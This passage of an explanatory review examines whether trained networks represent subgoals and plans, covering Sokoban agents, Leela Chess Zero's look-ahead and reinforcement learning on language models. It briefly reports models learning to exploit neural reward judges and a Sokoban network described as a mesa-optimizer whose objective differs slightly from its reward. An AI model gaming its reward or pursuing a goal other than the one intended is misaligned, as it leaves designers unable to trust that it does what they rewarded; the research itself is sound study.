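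The network could also represent the order of its steps through channels that cover different time ranges. Some channels mainly represent pushes in the next 10 steps, and others represent pushes 10 to 50 steps away. Suppose one box has to cross a square going right and another has to cross it later going down. The long-term "down" channel is active on that square from early on, but the short-term one activates only after the first box has crossed. These channels roughly divide the plan into sooner and later pushes, but the division doesn't follow where the network finishes with one box and starts on the next.

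The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another, and then returns to the first to save steps. Taufeeque and colleagues can't yet explain how the network decides when to switch boxes. In one level, the agent tried indefinitely to put two boxes on the same target, which suggests that whatever assigns boxes to targets isn't very reliable.

A route that ends on a target contains a subgoal in a weak sense, because it determines where the box should end up. There is good evidence that the network has subgoals of this kind, but no good evidence that it also marks one of them as the current one, as "the key is next" would in the key-and-chest grid. A more direct test would be to activate, at an empty square, the eight channels that mainly represent the locations of targets. If the network then routed a box there, that would show that the destination can be changed separately from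 the path.

### Building a route by hand

The 2025 study gives the most detailed account of where the routes come from. A small board can illustrate it, with walls all around the outside:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | | | | |
| **2** | agent | box | | |
| **3** | | | wall | wall |
| **4** | | | | target |

The solution is to push the box down twice and then right twice. The agent is already in position to push it right, but two pushes that way would put it in the corner at D2, where it would be stuck.

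The network has *path channels* for each direction. A high number at B2 in a "down" channel means that a box on B2 should go down. The numbers below are made up, and the example leaves out pushes up and left, which don't help on this board.

At the start, kernels that respond to the view of the board activate a few squares near the box and the target. At B2, both "down" and "right" rise to 0.5. Only a push right from C4 can put the box on the target, so "right" becomes active there too.

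**Extending.** Other kernels lengthen each path one square at a time. From the box, "down" spreads from B2 to B3, and "right" spreads from B2 to C2. From the target, "right" spreads backwards from C4 to B4. A push down from B3 would bring the box to B4, where the path to the target begins, so the two pieces form a complete route. Separate kernels handle going straight and turning. The kernels for going straight have larger weights, so paths tend to turn only when they can't continue straight.

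**Pruning.** Meanwhile, the other path has spread from C2 to D2, where it meets the outer wall. Walls produce negative numbers in the path channels, and the kernels that extend paths also carry these back along the path, from D2 to C2 to B2. This might, for example, lower "right" at B2 from 0.5 to 0.2, while the connection to the target raises "down" to 0.8.

Channels for different directions compete by suppressing each other on the same square. If "down" starts at 0.8 and "right" at 0.2, and each is reduced by half of the other's starting value, "down" falls to 0.7 and "right" to −0.2, which leaves the box with one route.

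**Acting.** To push the box down from B2, the agent must step down from B1. The network copies the box's arrow into the agent's channels, shifted up one square. The agent's channels also fill in the walk from A2 to A1 and B1. Four more channels pick out the arrow on the agent's own square, which is "up", and another four spread it across the whole board, where the output layer can read it. The agent then steps up. After each move, the new view of the board removes the arrow the agent just followed.

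A person solving this level would probably think "I need to get above the box", which is a clear subgoal. In this account, the network represents getting above the box only as a stretch of arrows that ends where the box's route begins.

The real network spreads each direction over several channels and does all of this across the whole board at once. Taufeeque and colleagues tested the main parts of their account separately. They first erased what chosen channels had carried over from earlier steps, leaving only what the network could recompute from a single view of the board. Erasing the 59 path channels reduced the share of medium-difficulty levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing 37 path channels chosen at random reduced it by 41.3%, so the difference isn't just due to the number of channels.

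To test the competition, the researchers used a level with two equally good routes and cut the connections between the "down" and "right" channels. Both routes then stayed active. To test the pruning, they made the negative numbers at a wall positive, and the network produced a route straight through the wall. They repeated this change in 512 levels at moments when an arrow was about to lose more than half its strength. It prevented this loss in 85% of cases in the long-term channels, but in only 49% in the short-term ones, where negative numbers also have other functions.

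The account also predicts that the network will fail when paths are too long, because path strength fades with distance and the network learned its weights on small boards. On long zigzag levels, it solved boards up to 15 × 15 but failed on larger ones. Multiplying the kernels that maintain the hidden state by 1.2, a fix the account also predicts, let it solve zigzags up to 25 × 25 with no further training.

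Four more networks trained from different random starting weights developed the same kinds of channels and kernels. In the main network, the competition between directions formed within 19 million steps, less than 1% of its training. But all five networks shared a design that suits Sokoban particularly well, because it stores information for each square and passes it between neighbours. Bush and colleagues found similar arrows in a ResNet, a common type of network with no memory between moves. The arrows for boxes became clearest around its tenth layer and those for the agent around its sixteenth, which suggests that it also computed the boxes' routes first.

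### Is it search?

Bush and colleagues say the network's method resembles a parallel *bidirectional search*, which works forwards from the start and backwards from the goal until the two searches meet. They base this mostly on watching the arrows develop.

Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, used this work to test teams of AI research agents. The agents were given a trained network and asked whether it plans, without access to the web or the original results. On average they recovered 8.33 of 11 findings. They did better on the findings from probing than on the others, and they missed the bidirectional planning. The test adds no new result about the Sokoban network, and it is weak as a replication because the models may have seen the original paper in training and Chung is an author of both papers. At most, it suggests that the arrows are easier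 to find than the method that produces them.

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded with low confidence that the network doesn't search, by which they meant comparing several plans and picking the best. They saw routes change over time but found no sign of competing plans being represented at once. They also couldn't find a value for each plan. A probe on the whole board could read the network's overall value estimate almost perfectly, but probes on single squares showed no pattern of values for different routes. Levels that needed more waiting time did not reliably require A*, a standard search algorithm, to examine more positions.

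Taufeeque and colleagues' 2025 study overturns part of this. On a board with two equally good routes, both appear in the path channels at the same time, until one suppresses the other. The researchers now call the method bidirectional search themselves, and they compare the strength of a path to a value because targets strengthen a path and obstacles weaken it.

Path strength is a poor measure of how good a plan is. In one experiment, the researchers started the network with two partly built routes for a box, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When each was two squares short, the network chose the longer one, although its six extra pushes would reduce the reward by at least 0.6. When they removed one more square from the longer route, the network chose the shorter one. The network apparently favours whichever route connects first, or connects most strongly. It usually finds short routes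 because they take fewer rounds to build.

That may also help explain the agent's mistakes in the corridor levels. The route from the near box to the near target is only one push long, so it is complete almost immediately, while the path from the far end is still growing. The +1 reward for filling a target also encourages these mistakes, and these experiments can't separate the two causes.

The network builds alternative plans, drops those that hit obstacles and keeps one that works. This is still not quite a search by the 2024 definition, because the network doesn't choose between plans by comparing their predicted outcomes, but it is one by a looser definition. The two groups agree on most of the facts and disagree largely about how much evaluation a search requires.

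In their 2025 study, Taufeeque and colleagues also call the network a *mesa-optimizer*, a term that Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced in 2019 for a trained system that pursues goals of its own through internal reasoning. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that the network's path strengths ignore the length of a route, whereas the reward penalizes every step, so what the network optimizes differs slightly from what its designers rewarded. This difference could be a side effect of how the network builds routes. The network still joins boxes to targets, which its designers wanted and rewarded for each box.

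## Do chess networks represent moves they have yet to play?

Chess seems like a good place to look for subgoals learned from a reward for winning, because each game has a single result and players often prepare moves several turns in advance. Researchers have found future moves in the activations of Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that chooses its moves with a neural network. However, Leela learns its moves from a search program that explicitly looks ahead, whereas the Sokoban network learned to plan without a search to copy.

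### What Leela learns from

Leela is an open-source recreation of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Leela's network takes in a position and outputs a *policy*, which gives a probability for each legal move, and a *value*, which estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. During a game, these outputs guide a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations by adding one position per visit. The search visits a move more often if the policy gives it a high probability or if the positions that follow it have good values. The engine then plays the move with the most visits.

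Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, describe what each output learns from. The value output learns from the final result of the game. The policy output learns from the share of visits that the search gave to each move. Suppose the search makes 600 visits from some position, 450 of them to a knight move, 120 to a rook move and 30 to a pawn move. The targets $v_m$ are then 0.75, 0.2 and 0.05, and training lowers the cross-entropy

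$$-\sum_m v_m \log p_m$$

where $p_m$ is the network's probability for move $m$. This sum is smallest when the network's probabilities match the targets.

So the value output has an outcome-only training signal, but the policy output learns from a detailed target that explicit look-ahead produces at every position. This is *distillation*, which means training one system to reproduce another's output. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender et al., 2026) describes the whole process as a cycle in which adding search to the network makes a stronger player, and training distils that player back into the network. In the paper's early experiments, networks became almost equally strong whether they learned from searches guided by a convolutional network or by a transformer. The strength of the player with search mattered far more to the results than the type of network inside it.

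Most of the studies below use a version of Leela that learned even less directly from game results. Its developers trained it by supervised learning on searches by an earlier model, as Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) note in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*.

If Leela represents a rook move two turns away, that may be because the search kept finding such moves and the network learned to reproduce its conclusions. But the network can't have copied the search step by step, because the visit counts it was trained on don't include the tree. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024), by contrast, trained a language model on search trees written out as text. The model learned to evaluate positions, extend the tree and pass the results back up within a single response. Leela's network had to learn its own way of reaching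 the search's conclusion in one pass. It is unknown whether training on game results alone would have produced the same method.

### Search first, network second

The board game Hex gives some evidence about the order in which the search and the network learn. Two players take turns filling cells, each trying to connect their own two sides of the board. Beginners learn a pattern called the *bridge*, in which two pieces have two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one cell, the player can fill the other, so the pieces are effectively connected.

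Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, examined 21 training snapshots of an AlphaZero-style agent on a 9 × 9 board. They trained linear probes to detect nine such patterns in its activations, using scrambled boards as a control. They also built boards on which the agent would lose unless it responded correctly to a pattern.

The search started to respond correctly before the network's policy output did. The agent's play on these boards also began to improve before probe accuracy did. Lovering and colleagues conclude that the search discovers the patterns and training then absorbs them into the network. This fits the distillation explanation, although the test boards favour the search because a wrong move loses quickly. Even a short search can therefore find the right move with little help from the network. The study didn't alter any activations, so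 it can't show whether the agent used the patterns the probes detected.

One of the patterns involves cells in Hex that are "dead", meaning that filling them can't affect who wins. At the end of training, the agent still wasted moves on dead cells in 25% of the tests, and the probes detected these cells less reliably than most other patterns. A wasted move in a won game doesn't change the result, so this kind of training gives the agent little reason to avoid it.

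### A knight sacrifice

Jenner and colleagues studied Leela's network without any search, so each move came from a single pass through its 15 layers. The network is a transformer with a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares. It computes a move's score from the final activations on just two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one where it lands (the target square). Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also store future moves in the activations for those moves' squares.

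The researchers count each player's turn as one move, so the third move is the player's own next move after the opponent's reply. They started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess website Lichess and kept those that Leela solved and a much smaller network found difficult. Leela had to give each of the player's correct moves a probability of at least 50%, and the small network at most 10%. The opponent's reply also had to be fairly obvious. About 22,500 puzzles remained. This selection favours positions that require look-ahead, so the results can show that Leela looks ahead but not how often.

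In one of the puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, and Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn. The capture opens a line for White's rook, which moves from d4 to h4 and gives checkmate. Someone who looked only one move ahead would think White had simply given away a knight.

Jenner and colleagues made a corrupted version of this position by changing what was on h6, a square the rook would attack from h4. The change makes the knight move a bad one for a reason the small network mostly misses. They then patched activations from the corrupted position into the original, one square and one layer at a time. In an early layer, the patch did the most damage on h6, where the two boards differ. In the middle layers, it did the most damage on h4, where the rook would land two moves later, and in the late layers, on g6, where the knight was about to land.

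The same sequence appeared on average across all the puzzles. In layer 10, patching the third move's target square reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Jenner and colleagues compared this with the most influential of the 61 other squares in each puzzle, excluding the corrupted square and the first move's target. Patching that square reduced the log odds by an average of 0.55, enough to lower 50% to 37%.

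For the rook's future move to affect the knight's present one, information has to get from h4 to g6. An attention head in the twelfth layer carries some of it. For every pair of squares, the head has a number that sets how much information passes from one to the other. Jenner and colleagues set one of these numbers to zero, the one for the link from the third move's target square to the first's. In more than 10% of puzzles, this reduced the log odds by over 1.5, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18%. That is a large effect for one of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network. In most puzzles the effect was smaller, so the network probably has other routes for the same information.

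Other heads pass information between squares that are a knight's, bishop's or rook's move apart. Jenner and colleagues used them to test whether the network computes what the third move would achieve, in puzzles whose solutions continue beyond that move. If that move was a rook move, they blocked the rook heads from carrying information out of the move's target square, except back to the square where the rook started. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

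They also trained a probe to find the third move's target square. If $h_y$ stands for the activations on square $y$, and $t$ is the target square of the first move, the probe's score for $y$ is

$$(U h_y)\cdot(V h_t) + c$$

where training sets the tables of weights $U$ and $V$ and the constant $c$. This is much like the calculation that an attention head uses to decide how strongly to link two squares. The probe was right 92% of the time on activations from the twelfth layer, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of the network. Such high accuracy is possible only because the selected puzzles have a single clear line of play, and the probe also gets the first move's target as an input.

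The evidence is strongest for sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures the piece that just moved there. The effects were generally much weaker in the remaining puzzles, where cutting the special link in the twelfth-layer head had less effect than cutting the head's other 4,095 links.

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) later found similar look-ahead in a newer Leela network, BT4. The study split the network's computation into thousands of simpler features and traced which ones led to a move. In what appears to be the same knight puzzle, features for a rook attack were active on h4, and other features passed this information back to g6. This is only one position, but the network and method both differ from those in the earlier work.

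### Longer lines and alternative moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) tests whether the network that Jenner and colleagues used represents the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's own third and fourth turns. Patching the fifth move's target square had a noticeable effect in most types of puzzle. Patching the seventh move's target square had a small effect, and probes identified that square only slightly better than in an untrained network. The twelfth-layer head that carries information from the third move to the first also does so from the fifth and, weakly, from the seventh.

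This head is most active when the opponent captures on the square where the player has just moved and the player's next move goes somewhere else. This pattern can occur at moves 1 to 3, 3 to 5 or 5 to 7. A mechanism that works at several points in a line could be part of a general planning method or a useful form of pattern matching. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't distinguish the two.

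Without search, BT4 also solves a smaller share of puzzles when checkmate is more turns away. Lin and colleagues report that it solves 99.6% of puzzles with checkmate in one turn, 89.0% of those with checkmate in three and 70.7% of those with checkmate in five.

Cruz also tested whether the network represents more than one line of play. The test used 609 puzzles selected from 4 million. In these, Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%, and each move had its own clear continuation, among other conditions. Patching the third-move square of one line often made the first move of the *other* line more likely. The effects were modest, but they suggest that the network represents both continuations and that both influence its choice. Lin and colleagues found that BT4 computes its top two moves largely separately. The 100 most influential features for each move overlapped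 by only 7% on average. Neither result shows that the network compares the two lines' predicted outcomes, as a search would.

### Solutions that the network drops

Sandmann and colleagues found that Leela's network sometimes computes the winning line and then plays something else. They used the *logit lens*, which switches off every layer after a chosen one and feeds the activations at that point to the policy output, to see which move the network would make if it stopped there. In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first at an intermediate layer but not at the end. They call these "forgotten puzzles".

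They collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles using nearly the same selection rules as Jenner and colleagues. They also required the network to play the rest of the solution correctly after being given the first move.

With 15 layers, one might rank the correct move first by chance, so Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles. They got similar results. The third move's target square was unusually influential in the middle layers, and a probe could identify the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles that the network solved. In one forgotten checkmate, cutting the single link in the twelfth-layer head reduced the probability of the correct move from 5.8% to 1.0%. Among the forgotten puzzles where patching had detected look-ahead and the correct move still ranked first just before the last layer, cutting the link removed that move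 from first place in 30% of cases.

The lost solutions are mostly aggressive. About 87% involve a sacrifice, and 77% start with a check. In 68% of cases, the network plays a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers favour safety, which would be sensible in most ordinary games. To test this, they used measures of king safety and threats from an older version of Stockfish, another chess engine. The early and middle layers favoured moves that threaten the opponent, while the late layers increasingly favoured moves that protect the player's own king or reduce the opponent's threats.

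They then pushed the activations in a direction that makes the network give less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. They calculated this direction from ordinary positions, not puzzles. Pushing just before the last layer recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the push led the network to solve 519 it had previously failed, but it got 129 wrong that it had previously solved. Random directions had much less effect.

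This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the problem, but 71.7% probably overstates how much it explains. With the same push, the network also solved 34% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the push must do more than uncover solutions the network had already found. Perhaps it makes the network more aggressive in general, which helps because the answer to a puzzle is so often a sacrifice.

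Lin and colleagues describe a similar case in BT4. White could checkmate immediately by capturing a pawn with the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of 28.8% and a different move, a pawn capture, 35.8%. Removing White's pawn on g2, which plays no part in the checkmate, raised the queen move's probability to 91.7%. They trace the mistake to features that treat White's defences as secure and so make the network favour cautious play.

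The training signal didn't directly cause the forgotten puzzles. When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on these puzzles, an average of 93.1% of its visits went to the correct move, so the policy output would have had a nearly correct target if the positions had come up in training. In 97% of the puzzles, the value output also rates the position after the correct move above the position after the move the network plays, although judging a position after the move is easier than finding the move.

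A network can therefore represent a plan without following it. In a forgotten puzzle, a probe could correctly read the rook's future checkmate from the activations, and someone relying on the probe would expect a sacrifice that the network doesn't play. An intervention wouldn't necessarily reveal the problem. Cutting the link still makes the sacrifice less likely, which shows that the plan influences the output, but a stronger influence can outweigh it in the last layer. A network that plays a bad move may also have represented the good one.

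### Is a future move a subgoal?

In the knight puzzle, the rook's move to h4 ends the game, so it is the goal rather than a subgoal. The subgoal would be to get the black pawn out of the way, but little evidence suggests that the network represents this as something to achieve. The pawn captures on the square where the knight landed, so patching that square can't separate the knight's move from the pawn's capture. When the opponent's reply lands on a different square, patching that square has little effect, although Cruz found that probes can often identify the reply.

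In the longer puzzles, the third move is closer to a subgoal because it is an intermediate step. The experiment with the blocked heads suggests that the network chooses its first move partly because of what the third would lead to. That makes the third move a subgoal in the same weak sense as a box's route in Sokoban, but it is still a single move in a specific line. The network also starts afresh at every position, so it can't carry a plan from one turn to the next.

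Human players have longer-lasting aims, such as settling a knight on a strong central square. Research on AlphaZero and Leela offers only starting points for finding such aims in networks. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) showed that probes can read many human chess concepts from the network, but these concepts describe the current board, not what the player is trying to achieve. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) looked for concepts that unfold over several moves by finding directions in the activations that separate the line AlphaZero chose from lines its search rejected. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) extended this approach to Leela. Such a direction might represent an aim, or it might only reflect that the chosen line is better.

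A test for strategic subgoals could start with quiet positions in which a white knight on e2 can reach d5 through either c3 or f4. The researcher would train a probe to predict from the activations whether the network will bring the knight to d5. The pattern the probe finds should be the same for both routes, and it should fade if the researcher adds a black pawn on e6, which could capture a knight on d5. The researcher would then add the pattern to the activations in positions where the network would not otherwise bring the knight to d5. The network should now move the knight there by whichever route is open. The network has no memory between turns, so the researcher would have to repeat the edit at every move.

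Even a clear success in Leela would leave distillation as a possible explanation. To rule it out, researchers would need to run the same test on a network trained on wins and losses alone, without search at any stage.

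## Do language models rewarded for final answers learn new subgoals or reuse old ones?

Leela's network learned from a search program, whereas language models learn from human writing before they receive any reward. In that writing, people often state what they need to do next and then do it. If a model later solves equations by writing "first, isolate x", the reward may have taught it this step or only made it use the step more often.

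### A reward for the right answer

Final answers are easiest to reward when a program can check them, so researchers call the method *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. The program compares the model's answer with the known one in mathematics, and runs the model's code on test cases in programming.

The first prominent case with published details was DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek describes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek started from a base model (one that has finished pretraining on text but has had no reinforcement learning) and skipped the usual stage of training on worked solutions. The model attempted each question 16 times, and GRPO compared the attempts. The reward for an attempt was

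$$R = R_{\text{accuracy}} + R_{\text{format}}$$

with equal weight on both parts. The accuracy reward depended on whether the final answer was right. The format reward was for putting the reasoning between two tags. DeepSeek's researchers didn't use a neural network to judge the answers or the reasoning, because they had found that models learn to exploit such judges.

The format reward isn't strictly outcome-only, but it provides little training signal about subgoals. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so once all 16 attempts use the tags, the format reward cancels out and only correctness matters. The designers also prompted the model to reason before answering, without favouring any particular intermediate steps.

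Over 10,400 training steps of 512 attempts each, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses grew much longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried alternative approaches. In one example, an intermediate version stops in the middle of an equation, writes "Wait, wait" and starts again.

(DeepSeek-R1, the better-known model that followed, is less useful here. It also trained on thousands of examples of reasoning written in a conversational style, and its rewards covered things like helpfulness and sticking to one language.)

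DeepSeek's researchers describe these habits as emerging from the reward, but the base model had already read a lot of mathematics and code, including many examples of step-by-step reasoning. Some of the web pages it read contained answers written by OpenAI's models. An appendix to *DeepSeek-R1* says that this exposure let the model produce plausible candidate solutions, from which reinforcement learning could pick out the good ones. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati similarly says that if the right answer is already among a base model's 15 most likely guesses, training can move it to first place.

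### What the base model can already solve

One way to test this is to give the base model more attempts. The measure is *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 72% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts. Pass@k for a large $k$ therefore comes closer to measuring what a model can do at all, while pass@1 measures how reliable it is.

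Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of ten problems. After training, it has a 90% chance on six of them and no chance on the other four. Its pass@1 has risen from 5% to 54%, but its pass@128 has fallen from almost 100% to 60%.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in real models. Its main mathematics comparison used models of up to 32 billion parameters that other researchers had trained with GRPO, using a reward for correctness but none for format. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On one benchmark, the largest base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. In a separate training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose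 from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell.

Lucky guesses could explain some of the base models' success, since many mathematics answers are small whole numbers. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved. They found at least one solution with correct reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems in a grade-school set and 5 of 6 in AIME 2024. They found the same pattern in programming, where a guess almost never passes all the tests.

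They went further and argued that the trained model's *reasoning paths* were already in the base model. For two AIME problems, they measured how predictable the trained model's solutions were to the base model, using *perplexity*:

$$(p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_T)^{-1/T}$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the solution, and $p_1$ to $p_T$ are the probabilities the base model gives to those tokens in order. The trained model's solutions had low perplexity, similar to that of solutions the base model tended to write.

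This is weaker evidence than the pass@k results because it covers only two problems and because perplexity averages over every token, which can hide a few important decisions. For example, ten tokens in a 1,000-token solution might determine which step comes next. If the base model gives each of those ten a probability of 10% instead of near certainty, the perplexity rises by only about 2%, but the chance of making all ten choices falls to one in ten billion.

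Yue and colleagues showed that their main test can detect new abilities. A model that learned from solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 stayed well above its base model even at large $k$. However, one of their programming models trained for only 832 steps, compared with DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 10,400, and they leave open whether a model trained for longer would overtake its base model.

Other work also points towards reuse. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models mainly learn *when* to use habits that their base models already have. It cites another finding that starting a response with a short cue, such as "Alright" for the model Qwen3, recovers much of the improvement from reinforcement learning.

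The changes inside the networks look simple too. Training changes many tables of weights, and the changes to each table can be written as a sum of simpler tables, each made by multiplying one column of numbers by one row. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) kept only the largest of these simpler tables for each table of weights and scaled it up to the size of the full change. This recovered over 99% of the improvement in reasoning on average. For a table with 4,000 rows and columns, this describes the change with 8,000 numbers instead of 16 million. The same method didn't work for models that learned by imitating worked solutions. These results fit the idea that reinforcement learning mostly redirects what a network already computes, but a simple change in weights can have complicated effects, and the researchers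 didn't look for subgoals.

### Four habits in a number game

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) studied several habits, including setting subgoals. Their main task was Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

They looked for four habits in what models wrote:

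- *subgoal setting*, such as deciding to make an 8 first
- *backward chaining*, which means working back from the target (32 is 4 × 8, so an 8 would help)
- *verification*, or checking a result
- *backtracking*, or giving up on an approach that isn't working

Two base models of about the same size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, began with similarly low scores. After 250 steps of the same reinforcement learning, Qwen solved about 60% of problems and Llama about 30%. Before training, Qwen had shown all four habits more often than Llama.

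To test whether the habits caused the difference, Gandhi and colleagues first trained the models briefly on Countdown solutions written by another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a step they call *priming*. One set of solutions used all four habits, another used only backtracking, and three more combined backtracking with one of the other habits. After priming with these habits, Llama improved at least as much as Qwen during reinforcement learning.

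In the study's controls, priming Llama with solutions that had empty reasoning left it at about 30–35%, and so did priming it with solutions padded with meaningless filler to the same length as the real ones. So Llama didn't improve just because it had room to write more. But when the solutions contained the four habits and reached wrong answers, Llama did as well as it had after priming with correct ones. Apparently, showing how to approach a problem mattered more than showing correct answers.

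Priming on Countdown might teach something specific to Countdown, so Gandhi and colleagues also tried general mathematical text. They selected web documents that showed the four habits, had a language model rewrite them as questions with reasoning and answers, and trained Llama on 8.3 million tokens of the result, compared with the 14.8 trillion used to train DeepSeek's base model. Llama again matched Qwen after reinforcement learning, while a version trained on similar documents without the habits improved little.

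This is strong evidence that a final reward works much better when the model already has useful habits, but weaker evidence about subgoals. Backtracking and verification mattered most in Countdown. After priming with all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened those two and reduced subgoal setting and backward chaining. When the priming included only subgoal setting and backtracking, subgoal setting persisted. Every set of examples with real habits included backtracking, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of subgoal setting.

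The decline may have occurred because, with only a few numbers to combine, trying combinations is quicker than choosing an intermediate target, which would probably not be true of a long proof. The model might also have kept using subgoals without announcing them. Something similar happened with verification late in training, when Qwen stopped writing comments such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and simply tried one combination after another until it found the answer. The study used a language model to identify these habits in text, so its results can't show whether a model was doing latent planning.

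### Subgoals from predicting other agents

Kobayashi and colleagues examined the internal representations of networks that controlled agents instead of writing text. As described earlier, networks trained only to predict the next actions of expert agents came to encode which coloured location the expert was heading for. This would reduce prediction errors, because which way an expert turns at a junction depends on its destination.

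There were two versions of the task. One was a grid world, and the other was a simulated four-legged robot, called the "ant", that moves by controlling its individual joints. In both, the add-ons that steer the network towards a chosen location work by changing its activations $e$ at one layer:

$$e \leftarrow e + U e$$

Each subgoal has its own table of weights $U$, called a *controller*. The researchers trained these controllers while keeping the network's own weights fixed. The amount added depends on $e$, so the same controller can have different effects in different situations. This is necessary because a subgoal like "go to blue" requires moving left in some places and right in others.

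The controllers worked best near the middle of the network. In the grid world, probes could read the subgoal from the middle layers onward, so the best place to read a subgoal isn't necessarily the best place to change it. The controllers probably work less well in later layers because those layers are already turning the subgoal into a particular move.

So far, the researchers had to supply the subgoal labels. They then added a second network, the *metacontroller*, to find the subgoals without labels. It reads the first network's activations and produces a short code $z$, from which it makes a controller. At each step, it also sets a switch β between 0 and 1:

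$$z_t = \beta_t \tilde z_t + (1-\beta_t) z_{t-1}$$

where $\tilde z_t$ is a newly proposed code. If β is 0, the metacontroller keeps the old code, and if β is 1, it replaces it. During this stage, the metacontroller sees the whole episode, including the future. It learns to produce codes that help predict the expert's actions, with a penalty on how much information the codes carry.

Training didn't directly penalize frequent switching, but β stayed near 0 for most of each episode and jumped to about 1 when the expert turned towards a new location. In the ant task, the switches divided the episodes almost perfectly, although the robot moves continuously. Individual codes also came to mean things like "go to blue" and worked in new layouts.

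This worked only when the first network learned to predict actions beforehand and then stayed fixed. When the researchers trained both networks together, the metacontroller usually switched only once, at the start of an episode. Kobayashi and colleagues conclude that ordinary prediction had already organized the activations around subgoals, and that further joint training lost this structure. The result depends on a favourable setting, since the tasks consist entirely of trips between marked locations and the penalty encourages compact codes. Natural divisions would be harder to find in a mathematical proof.

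In the last experiment, the agent got a single reward for completing a whole sequence of locations. The new sequences were longer and in orders that the network had never seen. Kobayashi and colleagues first fine-tuned the original network with GRPO, but it completed a sequence only about once in a million attempts, too rarely for GRPO to work.

They then applied the reward to the codes instead of the moves, a method they call *internal RL*. A new policy, without access to future steps, chooses a code based on the activations so far, and that code stays active until the switch triggers a new choice. Everything else is fixed. With this method, the agent learned to complete most of the sequences.

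Choosing whole trips makes success more likely. If a task required visiting four locations in a particular order, with six to choose from each time, random choices would succeed once in 1,296 attempts. It also makes credit assignment easier, because a successful attempt contains four choices to reinforce instead of dozens of moves. A version that had to pick a new code at every step also started with a fairly high success rate, but it failed to learn.

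So the agent reused its subgoals and learned a new order for them. GRPO, which is ordinary training with a final reward, couldn't make use of the subgoals, even though the original network already encoded them and a researcher could activate them. A subgoal representation from pretraining may therefore be little help to a model whose individual actions never happen to combine into a success. Kobayashi and colleagues caution that their setting is controlled, and they haven't tried internal RL on a large language model.

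### Building longer steps out of short ones

The best evidence that rewarding final answers can teach a model something new comes from Abdulsalam and colleagues, who controlled everything their model saw in pretraining. Their task is a puzzle in which certain short strings of letters can be replaced by single letters. If "ae" can become "c" and "bc" can become "a", then "bae" can become "bc" and then "a".

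In pretraining, the model saw random chains of single steps, each of which shortened or lengthened a string. It then had to reduce a given string to a target letter, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. A program checked that each line had the right form and began with the string from the previous line, but not that the steps obeyed the rules. An illegal step could therefore earn the reward if it led to the right letter.

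The model could write at most 256 tokens. A solution written one step at a time just fit within this limit at the easiest of the five difficulty levels but was too long at the higher levels, so the model could solve those problems only by finding a shortcut.

Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 17.5% of 80 test problems when given 1,024 attempts at each. It solved 62.5% at the easiest level and none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels. After training with GRPO, it could solve problems at those two levels within 16 attempts. This is the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found, because here the base model fails even with 64 times as many attempts.

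Even with no successes in about 33,000 attempts (1,024 on each of 32 problems), the model's average chance of success could still have been around one in ten thousand. But the training problems came only from the three easiest levels, with 60% from the easiest. The model could learn shortcuts on problems it sometimes solved and apply them to problems it had always failed, much as Ran-Milo and colleagues' models learned long chains from short ones.

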